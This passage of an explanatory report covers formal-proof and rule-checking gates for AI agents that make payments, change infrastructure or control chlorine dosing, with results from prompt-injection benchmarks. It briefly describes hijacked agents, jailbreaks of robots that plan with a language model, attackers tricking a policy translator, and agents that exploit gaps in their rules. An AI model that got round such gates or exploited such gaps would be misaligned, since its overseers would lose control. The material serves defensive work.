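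Edits to files need the check more, because a wrong edit may not produce an error. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and somebody has since added a line at the top, the edit replaces the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made edits by line number corrupt 99.1% of files without warning. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing failed when the text didn't match. A tool that requires a clear match made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but completed only 51% of the edits in files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method.

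These checks assume a mistaken agent, not a malicious one, and they don't judge whether a valid command is a good idea, so they could allow one that deletes the water company's live database. Most of the errors were artificial, and Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid. The useful lesson for a gate is to have the agent identify what it wants to change by content rather than position. The gate can then reject a request to delete "the database named billing_2019, last changed on 3 March" if no database matches that description, whereas it can't check whether "the third database in the list" is the one the agent meant.

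### Attacks stopped, work lost and rules written by hand

| System and test | Attacks or errors | Ordinary work | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, DTap, read-only | Direct attacks 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% | People review descriptions of 199 tools |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% | A model drafts 45 rules, people correct them |
| Cedar at AWS's gateway | No figure from AWS | No figure from AWS | People, in Cedar or in plain language that AWS converts |
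| FORGE, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | People, or a model whose translation people check |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | A model, for each task, plus a few general rules by hand |
| ActGov, AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | A model drafts, Z3 checks, people review |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 20.4% | A model plans each task; separate security rules also apply |
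| Althoubi's command check | Catches 95.8% of invalid commands | Wrongly flags 10.0% of valid ones | Nobody; it reads the programs' help text |

The rows use different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The 6.1% in the ActGov row and the 39.9% in the Progent row are both attack success rates for undefended agents on AgentDojo, and the gap probably reflects newer models and different attacks more than the defences. Nearly every system brings attack success close to zero, which a gate can easily do by refusing enough actions. The systems differ much more in how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete, and those results depend heavily on whether the rules fit the task.

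Even with these proofs, someone still has to decide what the rules should be. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates part of this work. It derives Cedar's list of allowed terms from the tools' definitions, then has one model write rules from the agent's instructions and company documents and uses other checks to find faults in them. That saves typing, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that a translating model can omit a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement in the document has a rule and that every rule has a requirement behind it. A finance manager could do this for the water company's payments in an afternoon, but she couldn't do it for new rules on every task, which is a reason to keep the rules for the top tier few and fixed.

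The company's gate could apply a fixed rule to each call first and, if the rule blocks the call, let the agent submit a proof as it would to the Airlock. Routine invoices would pass at once, and the invoice blocked by the assumed 300 euros of card charges could still be paid once the agent had read the real figure and proved the payment safe. The cap would be secure only if engineers had proved that the fixed rule enforces it, because the agent would not have to prove that payments allowed by the rule are safe.

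## Payments, infrastructure commands and machines

A gate that applies fixed rules first and then accepts proofs can be no more reliable than its model of what each call can do. That model is much easier to write for a bank balance than for a water pipe.

### Payments: who may spend, and on what

Only a few facts matter for a payment: the balance, the amounts already reserved, the approved payees and the invoices the company has paid. Software can read them exactly because money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's ledger. Rules about them can also be exact, such as a monthly cap, a list of payees or a ban on paying the same invoice twice.

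The main products on sale don't prove theorems about any of this. OpenAI began to release ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without access to the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. This is close to strong customer authentication, since a person approves each purchase.

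OpenAI doesn't intend to keep a person involved in every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes the likely replacement, in which users set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when the agent must ask. A gate could check each of these rules.

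Several American financial firms have instead shut outside agents out. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, addressed the matter on its earnings call of 13 October 2026. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) quotes him as calling it "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" to let in just any outside agent. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said that his firm blocks agents because it wants control over authentication and the customer's experience, but that it doesn't have to block many.

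Banks have a practical reason to block agents. Some customers give an agent their login and password, and a person in the industry told Dunya News that a bank can't treat the resulting transactions as unauthorised. To the bank, the agent looks like the customer. Blocking agents avoids this problem but leaves customers without a safe way to delegate a payment.

### Spending mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to provide one. It replaces the shared password with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose the water company needs a new chlorine sensor, and the clerk wants the assistant to buy one for at most 900 euros from either of two suppliers by Friday. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase with no person present:

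1. The assistant writes the limits into two open mandates. One covers the items and merchants, the other the budget, payees and payment methods.
2. The clerk reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a program that may not use a language model. The signed mandates name the assistant's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The assistant fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
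4. The assistant signs two closed mandates for that exact checkout. A digital fingerprint of the checkout ties them to it.
5. The merchant checks the items against the clerk's limits. The company that holds the card details checks the payment and releases a payment credential. The merchant's payment processor then checks that the credential is for this checkout.
6. Each side issues a signed receipt, which either can produce in a dispute.

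The AP2 specification requires ordinary deterministic code for all of these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses language models to communicate. AP2 therefore combines a verified signature scheme with a rule check, which provides the signed record and part of the decision procedure but no theorem about the payment.

The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, but relies on that agent not to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt has failed. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule and buy two sensors, each under 900 euros. The company that releases the card credential should therefore keep its own record of what each open mandate has already paid for.

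In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in AP2 and three rival protocols. They described each protocol in Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about an exchange of messages or finds a sequence of events that violates it. Their model lets an attacker read, alter and repeat messages on open channels, and it treats the agent as untrusted. A typical rule is that every delivery must follow a confirmed payment for the same transaction. If Tamarin found a counterexample, the researchers checked that the specification really allowed those events. They then added the smallest missing condition and confirmed that the repaired protocol satisfied the rule and could still complete a normal purchase.

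They found 40 undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2. One of the AP2 problems would matter to the clerk. If an open mandate names a supplier without an identification number, AP2's sample code compares only the supplier's name and website, so a different merchant record with the same name and website passes. Requiring an authenticated number would fix this.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim that anyone can exploit all 40 in live systems, because a payment company may add checks that the specification leaves out. Their proofs hold for their models, which people wrote by reading prose and code. Tamarin checked all 529 statements in under two minutes, so a protocol's designers could run such an analysis on every new version.

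### Trades checked in Lean

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which would require a formal proof for each trade by a financial firm's agent. Before trading starts, compliance officers write the firm's limits in English. Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, translates them into Lean, and the firm stores the translation. When the agent proposes a trade, software combines the trade's details with the firm's current figures to produce a statement to prove. The trade goes to the market only if Lean verifies that it meets every limit.

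This suits the American market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, because the rule requires brokers to apply fixed limits on capital and order size before sending an order. The design resembles LeanGuard with a machine translator in front, and the translator is the weak part. Rashie's example policy forbids trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Suppose a firm starts the day with a million dollars and has used 400,000 when the agent proposes a trade of 80,000. If "available" means the morning figure, the limit is 100,000 and the trade passes. If it means what is left, the limit is 60,000 and the trade fails. Both definitions are valid mathematics, so Lean would not catch a translator that chose the wrong one.

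Rashie correctly argues that Lean's error messages let Aristotle repair its mistakes and that the result is correct relative to the formal statement, but this doesn't help here because the formal statement itself might be wrong. The paper also discusses attackers who trick the translator into mapping a forbidden action to a permitted one. Its last defence against them is a sealed environment that would contain a malicious proof's effects. A trade has to leave that environment to take effect, so this defence wouldn't stop a bad trade that the gate had approved.

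The protocol's advertised speed of five microseconds comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, and Rashie reports no tests of the protocol itself. The proposed rollout starts sensibly, with a first phase in which the gate blocks nothing and the firm compares the gate's decisions with those of human compliance staff. In the example, this comparison would expose the ambiguity only once someone proposed a trade between $60,000 and $100,000, so the firm should test made-up trades in that range instead of waiting for real ones.

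### Authority to pay and the right purchase

Suppose the assistant buys a sensor for 640 euros from an approved supplier on Thursday. Every signature is valid and the purchase exceeds no limits. But the sensor is accurate only to within 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the treatment works needs one accurate to within 0.1.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. All the merchants deliver what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that existing dispute procedures don't clearly settle who bears the loss, and wants the industry to decide this in advance, perhaps by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

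Merchants can also fail to receive the limits a user has set on an agent. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The retailer sees a valid token because the user granted the agent a general permission weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider. AP2's open mandates would help here because the agent would have no signed permission for that task.

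They would help with the sensor too, if the clerk had listed the exact part number among the acceptable items. As people write down more of what they want, more of what makes a purchase good becomes part of what the agent is authorized to buy. Wagman's suggested condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", is as exact as a price limit, but for a vague condition such as "a hotel that the children will like", a proof could at most show that the hotel has certain features, such as a pool.

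*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) addresses what nobody can settle before the money moves. It separates six questions about an agent's transaction: whether the agent had authority, what it did, whether that met the request, who caused any failure, what the loss was, and what should happen to the money. Payment systems mostly address the first. *RAILS* would have the parties sign a precise description of the task, including which kinds of evidence count. After the agent acts, a panel of checkers (programs, language models or people) judges the result, and each checker must declare the evidence it relied on. The payment stays provisional until the decision is final.

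The formal property is that no financially significant settlement may rest on weaker evidence than the parties agreed to. For the sensor, the task description could require a calibration certificate from a laboratory, so that the assistant's own assurance couldn't release the money. A forged certificate could still release it, as with any signed record. The rule also works only where someone can hold the money back, so it wouldn't have helped with a bank transfer that the fraudster had already withdrawn.

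### Infrastructure: the access rules

A company's IT systems have far more state than a ledger, including every server, network rule, permission and database. Much of that state exists as configuration files that software reads literally, so engineers can prove properties of them.

Suppose a contractor needs the pump logs, and the assistant drafts a rule that lets him read every folder whose name starts with "logs". The company also has a folder called "logs-billing", which holds customers' addresses. A person skimming the rule might miss this. A solver wouldn't, provided the gate asks it the right question:

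for every request r, if the new policy allows r, then the old policy or the approved change allows r.

A request consists of a person, an action, a target and circumstances such as the network address. The solver searches for a request that breaks the statement and finds one, the contractor reading a file in "logs-billing". If there were none, the statement would hold for every possible request, and there are far too many to test one by one.

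AWS has for years checked access policies with a tool called Zelkova, which translates them into logical formulas. Neha Rungta of AWS reported in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) that its solvers were answering about a billion such queries a day, many of them to check whether a customer's stored data was open to the public. AWS also lets customers compare a new policy with a reference policy before applying it. AWS's policy checking is probably the most mature formal checking on the market for a hybrid gate.

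The result applies only to the policies that the solver receives. It doesn't rule out the contractor sharing his password, or a web application with its own access to the billing folder showing the contents to anyone who asks.

### Infrastructure: the planned change

Many firms describe their servers and databases in files and use a program such as Terraform to make the real systems match. Before it changes anything, Terraform can produce a plan that lists each thing it would create, alter or destroy. A gate can reject any plan that would destroy something labelled "live". Because the list is finite, a simple loop can check this without searching for a proof. Open Policy Agent and Sentinel are common tools for writing such rules.

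Checking the Terraform plan catches mistakes that checking the request would miss. For some databases, turning on encryption makes Terraform destroy the database and create an empty encrypted one. This deletion appears in the plan but not in a request to "turn on encryption".

However, a Terraform plan only predicts what the provider will do. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if another Terraform run has changed its records since the plan was saved, but it can miss a change that somebody made by hand in the provider's control panel. Some values are unknown until the provider assigns them. The provider can also do things that the plan doesn't list, such as deleting a server's attached disk along with the server. A proof about the plan therefore has to be combined with an assumption that the provider does what the plan lists and nothing else, and customers have to base that assumption on documentation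 and experience.

### Working on a copy

For data, a company can avoid forecasting. Tools such as lakeFS and Dolt let a user create a branch, a working copy that shares storage with the original until one of them changes. The agent edits the branch, and the system merges it into the live data only after a program checks the result. The merge happens in a single step, so readers of the live data never see a half-finished change.

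In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025), Jacopo Tagliabue and Ciro Greco had agents repair broken data-processing jobs on a branch that could merge only after correctness checks passed. Despite the title, the checks ran code on the data and did not prove theorems. For a rule about data that already exists, such a check is as good as a proof. For example, a program can establish that every customer has exactly one tariff by checking all 40,000 customers.

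The check has to cover the merged result. Suppose the assistant, working on a branch of the data, moves every customer off an old tariff and deletes it. Meanwhile, a clerk signs up a new customer on that tariff in the live data. Both versions satisfy the rule, but the merged data has a customer on a deleted tariff. The system should either rerun the checks on the merged data or refuse to merge if the live data has changed since the branch began.

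A branch holds only data. If a job the agent runs also emails 40,000 customers about their new tariff, discarding the branch won't recall the emails. The agent's environment therefore needs the same outbound restrictions as any other isolated command line.

### What can be proved about the database deletion

The water company's old database shows where the exact part of such a proof ends. The company would like to know that it can get the data back:

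for every state that the deletion could lead to, restoring the backup in that state gives exactly the tables that the database held just before.

The gate needs three facts to prove this. The first is that the backup is complete, which a program checks by restoring it to a spare machine and comparing fingerprints of every table with the original. The second is that the original hasn't changed since the backup, which the company ensures by withdrawing everyone's write permission before making the copy. The third is what else the delete command removes, which comes from a model of the command. If the provider keeps backups on the same storage volume as the database, deleting the volume destroys both, so the statement is false and the gate blocks the command.

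The assistant shouldn't supply any of these facts. The gate should run the test restore itself, and the assistant's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete the backup afterwards. If the provider keeps backups for ninety days, the proof holds only for those ninety days.

Nobody can prove that the data is no longer needed. The gate can establish from the access logs that no program has opened the database in the last three months, but this check could miss an accountant's script that runs every January. A common remedy is to block access for a while before deleting and wait for complaints. A 48-hour delay would catch a program that runs daily, but catching the accountant's script could take a year. Since storing an old billing database costs little, the best choice may be to keep an archived copy indefinitely.

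### The chlorine change as a bound

For machines, the state is a physical quantity, such as the amount of chlorine in the water, rather than a record. The company knows it only through slightly inaccurate instruments, so a useful proof must cover every true value that fits the readings.

The numbers in this example are invented. The chlorine concentration in water leaving the works must stay between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre. The sensor reads 0.90 and is accurate to within 0.10. The flow meter reads 100 cubic metres an hour and is accurate to within 5%. Before the next reading, the water may use up more or less chlorine than now, which can shift the concentration by 0.10 either way. The assistant proposes increasing the chlorine the pump adds by 30 grams an hour.

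Thirty grams an hour spread over F cubic metres an hour raises the concentration by 30/F milligrams per litre. So the statement is that

0.5 ≤ c + 30/F + d ≤ 1.5

for every c from 0.80 to 1.00, every F from 95 to 105 and every d from −0.10 to 0.10. The highest possible value is 1.00 + 0.316 + 0.10, or about 1.42. The lowest is 0.80 + 0.286 − 0.10, or about 0.99. Both are inside the limits, so the proof exists, and Lean or a solver could find it at once.

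If the company had fitted the cheaper sensor, accurate only to within 0.20, the highest value would be about 1.52 and the gate would refuse. The largest increase it could allow would be 28.5 grams an hour, compared with 38 with the better sensor. A more accurate sensor gives the agent more freedom without any change to the rules.

The proof does not guarantee a safe dose if the sensor is less accurate than its specification. If a film on the probe makes it read 0.90 when the water contains 1.40, the gate would accept the same proof and the concentration would rise to about 1.70. A burst main could also change the flow right after the check, or a worn pump could deliver more than its setting. Engineers can account for each of these faults by widening a range in the model, but if the ranges were wide enough to cover every fault, no dose would pass.

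Even a rough limit prevents the most extreme errors. In February 2021, somebody changed the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Officials blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. Requiring proof that the concentration stayed within any reasonable limit would have blocked the change in either case.

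### A simple controller in reserve

Refusing a dose change can itself leave the water unsafe, so the company also needs a safe fallback. Runtime assurance provides one by keeping a second controller ready. Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, unverified controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor watches the machine's state, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the machine reaches a state it can't recover from. For example, a system on F-16 fighters pulls the aircraft up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

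The engineers have to prove that the simple controller keeps the machine safe starting from any state in a certain region, and that the monitor always switches to it before the machine leaves that region. They don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, so it can be a neural network or an agent.

The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose the pump is too small to raise the concentration by more than 0.02 milligrams per litre each minute, whatever the assistant does. The monitor takes a reading every ten minutes, and the concentration may keep rising for five minutes after a switch. Keeping the concentration below 1.5 requires a margin of 0.10 for sensor error, 0.20 for the time between readings and 0.10 for the delay after a switch. The monitor must therefore switch at a reading of 1.1.

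That is strict enough to interfere with good decisions. The dose increase that the gate proved safe would bring the reading to about 1.2, causing the reserve controller to take over. With a reading every minute, the threshold becomes 1.28 and the assistant's change can stay in effect. More frequent checks allow the agent a wider range of actions here, as the better sensor did.

### Control barrier functions

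Unlike a reserve controller, which switches all at once, a control barrier function adjusts each command as little as possible to keep the system safe. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied the method in 2014 to cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and robotics researchers now use it widely.

The engineers choose a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. For the chlorine, h can be 1.5 − c, the margin below the upper limit. They then require every command to satisfy

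h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each step may use up at most the share γ of the remaining margin. After k steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times what it was at the start, so it never reaches zero and the system never leaves the safe region.

With γ at one half and a concentration of 1.0, the concentration can rise to at most 1.25 at the next step, then 1.375, then about 1.44. If the assistant asks for a dose that would bring the concentration to 1.4 immediately, the filter returns the nearest allowed dose, which brings the concentration to 1.25. The assistant can ask again at the next step. A second function, c − 0.5, protects the lower limit in the same way.

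The argument needs a command that satisfies the condition at every step, and sometimes none exists. If the water's chlorine demand can shift the concentration by more than the remaining margin in one step, no pump setting can guarantee that it stays within the limit. Engineers then have to keep the system further from that limit. They also need a model that predicts the next state from the current reading and the command, so a dirty sensor invalidates a barrier function's guarantee as easily as it invalidates the single proof.

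### Safety integrity levels

Because such models fail, industrial plants add protection that doesn't depend on them, for example a switch that cuts off the dosing pump if a separate sensor reads too high. The international standard IEC 61508 rates how reliable such a safety function must be. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
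|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If the assistant would cause a dangerous dose once in ten years, and the cutoff switch fails one time in 200, customers would get a dangerous dose about once in 2,000 years. The failure rate is roughly the share of time the switch is broken without anybody knowing, rather than a separate chance of failure on each request. A hijacked assistant would therefore gain little by asking for a dangerous dose a thousand times in an hour. Engineers reduce the failure rate by testing the switch regularly, which they call a "proof test", though it involves no formal proof.

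An agent would gain a great deal if it could access the cutoff's settings, so the cutoff has to be on equipment that no agent can contact. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down when their code caused a fault.

Software doesn't wear out, so the standard lists methods for each level rather than assigning software a failure probability. It highly recommends formal methods only at SIL 4. A gate that checks proofs could be part of a rated safety function, but a proof checker can't be rated on its own because the rating also covers the sensor, wiring and valve.

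### Robots that take instructions in words

In 2025, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that use a language model to plan their movements (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). In simulation and on a real robot, they used prompts designed to make the model ignore its safety training. The robots carried out 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 2.5% with it. The researchers report no loss of performance on safe plans.

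In RoboGuard, a separate language model, which the attacker can't prompt, turns general rules and the robot's current map into precise constraints. For example, "don't harm people" might become "never enter the corridor where the person is". An ordinary program then compares the plan with those constraints and changes it wherever they conflict. This formally guarantees that the plan meets the constraints, but the model may have written them from an out-of-date map, so the proof doesn't protect a person who isn't on the map.

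Official advice for industrial sites is more cautious. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers computers that run physical equipment. They say that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these systems. They also prefer sending data out of the control network to giving an AI system permanent access to that network.

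The hybrid can fit that advice if the assistant only proposes a dose and verified software with fixed limits makes the decision, but not if a language model chooses which dose changes need a proof.

### How far each proof holds outside the model

Payments suit formal proof because the rule is about the ledger entry itself. If the ledger shows 19,750 euros of spending, that is what the company has spent, and a correct theorem about the entry leaves little doubt about the amount. The ledger doesn't establish who the payee is or what the payment is for, so those remain uncertain.

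Infrastructure ranks second. Access policies alone would rank at least as high as payments, because the provider's software decides each request using the same policy that the solver analysed. Planned changes and deletions lower infrastructure's rank because their effects also depend on how the provider behaves and on forgotten programs.

Formal proof is least suited to machines, because it relies on sensor readings that can be wrong even when the software has no errors. A chlorine reading, for example, can drift from the actual level in the water. This limit matters because a machine can injure people, which a wrong payment usually can't. But engineers who work with machines expect their models to fail, so they have physical cutoffs and measured failure rates that payment systems and cloud platforms mostly lack.

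The domains also differ in how soon the company would discover that its model is wrong. It can compare its records with the bank's statement every evening, and it can have Terraform compare its files with the provider's systems every night. But a faulty chlorine sensor could go unnoticed if the company relies on that sensor's readings alone. The cheapest way to strengthen the dosing proof may be to have a technician test a tap water sample each morning and compare the result with the sensor's reading.

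## What a valid proof leaves unproved

A technician's morning test of the tap water checks whether the sensor's readings match the water, which no proof about the dose can establish. Every proof at the gate depends on facts like this. The main theorem about the Airlock covers only the gate's own records, and Ciliberto and colleagues identify three other conditions that must hold for it to protect anything in the world. The model of the tool must cover everything the tool can do (coverage), the recorded state must match the world (fidelity), and the rule about the records must capture what people wanted (adequacy). If any of these fails, a payment can have a valid proof and still do harm.

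### A fee missing from the model

D(i, s, s′) lists the outcomes in the model of a call. Write E(i, s, s′) for the outcomes that can really occur. Coverage requires that, for every call the model allows,

if E(i, s, s′), then D(i, s, s′).

Extra outcomes in the model only make the gate refuse some safe payments, but a missing outcome can let an unsafe payment through. Suppose the company has spent 15,150 euros this month and the model allows for fees of up to 50 euros. The largest modelled total after the 4,800-euro invoice is 20,000 euros, so the agent can prove the payment safe. But the bank now charges 60 euros for urgent transfers, and nobody has updated the model. The real total is 20,010 euros, which is over the cap even though every step of the proof is correct.

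Nobody can write down E completely, because it includes whatever the bank's computers and staff might do. The engineers can widen the model until they are confident, or they can get the bank to limit its actions. In the ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, each payment goes out as an instruction with its own spending limit, fees included. The engineers then don't need to predict fees, but the company relies on the bank to refuse any charge above the limit. If the bank tolerates overruns of 2%, the gate has to reserve the limit plus 2%.

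The model must also include changes that happen during a call but that the call doesn't cause. Ciliberto and colleagues sort these changes by how they behave. The examples here are from the water company.

| What can change | Example | What the model must include | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | The gate's own list of reservations | No outside changes | Rely on the record |
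| A history that only grows | The log of the bank's replies | New entries | Use facts about the past |
| Something within an agreed bound | Employees' card charges, up to 300 euros | Every permitted charge | Keep that much in reserve |
| Something at a bounded rate | The bill for rented computers | Rate times duration | Step in before the margin runs out |
| A promise with an expiry date | A supplier's price, held until Friday | The price until Friday | Finish in time or renew |
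| Something nobody here controls | A supplier cancels a delivery | Each possible outcome | Have a safe way to continue or stop |
| A reply to a request | The bank accepts or rejects a payment | Every reply the bank may give | Prove the call safe for all of them |

### A false supplier record

Fidelity requires the gate's records to describe the world correctly when the contract starts, and every later operation to keep them correct. For the ledger, "correctly" means that each payment satisfies

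amount charged ≤ limit the bank has issued ≤ amount the gate has reserved.

The total charged is at most the total reserved if the bank charges no more than it is instructed to and the instructed payments add up to no more than the gate has reserved. The engineers can prove the second condition, because the gate reserves the money before it sends each instruction, as long as no other program holds the bank credentials. The first condition depends on the bank.

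The supplier register is harder to keep correct. A forged letter might persuade a clerk to replace a pump supplier's account number with a fraudster's. If the specification allows payments only to accounts in the register, the agent can correctly prove that the account is there and then send 4,800 euros to the fraudster.

The company can reduce this risk by recording events instead of the conclusions drawn from them. The entry "This account belongs to the supplier" can be false from the start or become false later. The entry "On 3 March a clerk rang the supplier on its old number, and the person who answered confirmed the account" stays true whatever happens afterwards. Ciliberto and colleagues draw the same distinction for hotels. After a cancellation, a record that the hotel issued a confirmation is still true, but a record that the room is still held is not. An entry about a past event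 is easier to keep true but establishes less, so the company still has to decide whether a phone call is enough evidence to make a payment.

### A budget rule that a fraud satisfies

Adequacy requires that whenever the records are correct and satisfy the constraint, the world is safe in the sense the parties have written down. If "safe" means that the bank has charged at most 20,000 euros this month, this follows from the sum above. But with 14,900 euros already spent, the assistant can pay 4,800 euros to a fraudster and stay under the cap, because the cap doesn't restrict who is paid. The company wanted something closer to "we pay only for what we ordered and received". A proof that the rule keeps spending under the cap can't show that the cap was the right definition of safety.

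Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent that looks for the easiest permitted action will tend to find such gaps. They suggest a "formalizer" agent that drafts the rules, explains them in ordinary language and looks for outcomes that the rules permit but nobody wants. The formalizer might show the finance manager a month in which all 20,000 euros goes to an account that somebody added yesterday, and she would see the problem. They haven't tested the idea, and any gaps the formalizer missed would remain.

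### Whether anyone can write the model

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for guaranteed safe AI think that nobody can meet these conditions for the dangers that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, identifies Andrew Dickson's and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's critiques as the two most substantive.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a precise enough set of symbols for the physical world. Engineers formally checked the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this covered faults in the program, not the landing. The AI threats people fear most involve human bodies and minds, which are far harder to model than a landing. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a model, nobody would have the starting data. A Google project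 that took years mapped about a millionth of a human brain. A proof about a machine also can't show that a particular machine is the one the proof describes. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Martinez Suñe replied that a safety specification can include probabilities of harm, so the framework doesn't require a 0% failure rate. This answers the complaint about certainty but not the one about missing models, because calculating the probability still requires a model.

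In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says he likes formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers overclaim. He objects that neural networks are far too large for verification tools, a problem the hybrid avoids because nobody has to prove anything about the network. His objection to world models applies fully to the gate. He says that writing a world model doesn't solve the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit") because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

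Moving the problem helps if it ends up somewhere easier to inspect. With the gate, the water company has to know whether the bank ever charges more than 50 euros, which it can look up and put in a contract, instead of predicting what a language model will do after reading any email a stranger might send. Listing the possible outcomes of a payment also helps the company work out what could go wrong. The defence of the hybrid is therefore that a narrow action needs only a narrow model of its outcomes.

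The ledger supports this defence. One condition on the gate and one on the bank are enough to connect the records to the money charged. Neither requires a model of a person, but they don't establish who is behind an account.

The earlier example of computers rented at 30 euros an hour is nearly as good a case. The model needs a limit on the hourly cost, a limit on the stopping time and a guarantee that only the gate can start jobs. If the provider updates the bill only every six hours, the figure the gate reads may be up to 180 euros too low, so the gate has to add 180 euros to it. A separate charge for copying out the results would need its own allowance. The model is still narrow, but somebody has to read the whole price list to find every such charge.

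The dosing pump is a harder test. The proof in that example showed that the chlorine in water leaving the works stays between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre, which takes a small model of the sensor, the flow and the dose. But people want safe water at the tap, and chlorine breaks down in the pipes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water loses 10% of its remaining chlorine every hour, the farthest house is ten hours away and its tap needs at least 0.2 milligrams per litre. Water that leaves at 0.5 arrives at about 0.17, so the lower limit should have been about 0.58. If hot weather raises the loss to 15% an hour, the limit should be about 1.02. Although the pump's action is narrow, proving that the tap water has enough chlorine requires a model of miles of pipe as well.

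Dickson is right that a proof about the pump rests on an approximation. But the company doesn't need to simulate a human body, because regulators and scientists have already translated "safe to drink" into concentrations. The defence works only where somebody has done this, and nobody has done it for an email that might mislead a clerk. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would build a reliable model of human psychology, and what share of valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could verify the result. Under the hybrid, the agent can also do the unverifiable work, but without any guarantee about the result.

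### Bugs at the edges of verified software

Even if the model is right, the software around a proof can contain mistakes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

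"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs outside the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications or the tests of those specifications. For example, one system's algorithm assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but the system ran on a network that can do both, so a repeated message could replace new data with old. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a set of tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

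Later studies of other software found much the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews problems in CompCert, which translates C code into machine instructions. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the unverified last step, which prints the instructions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes a Claude agent's attack on a file-compression program verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the unverified part that opens archives.

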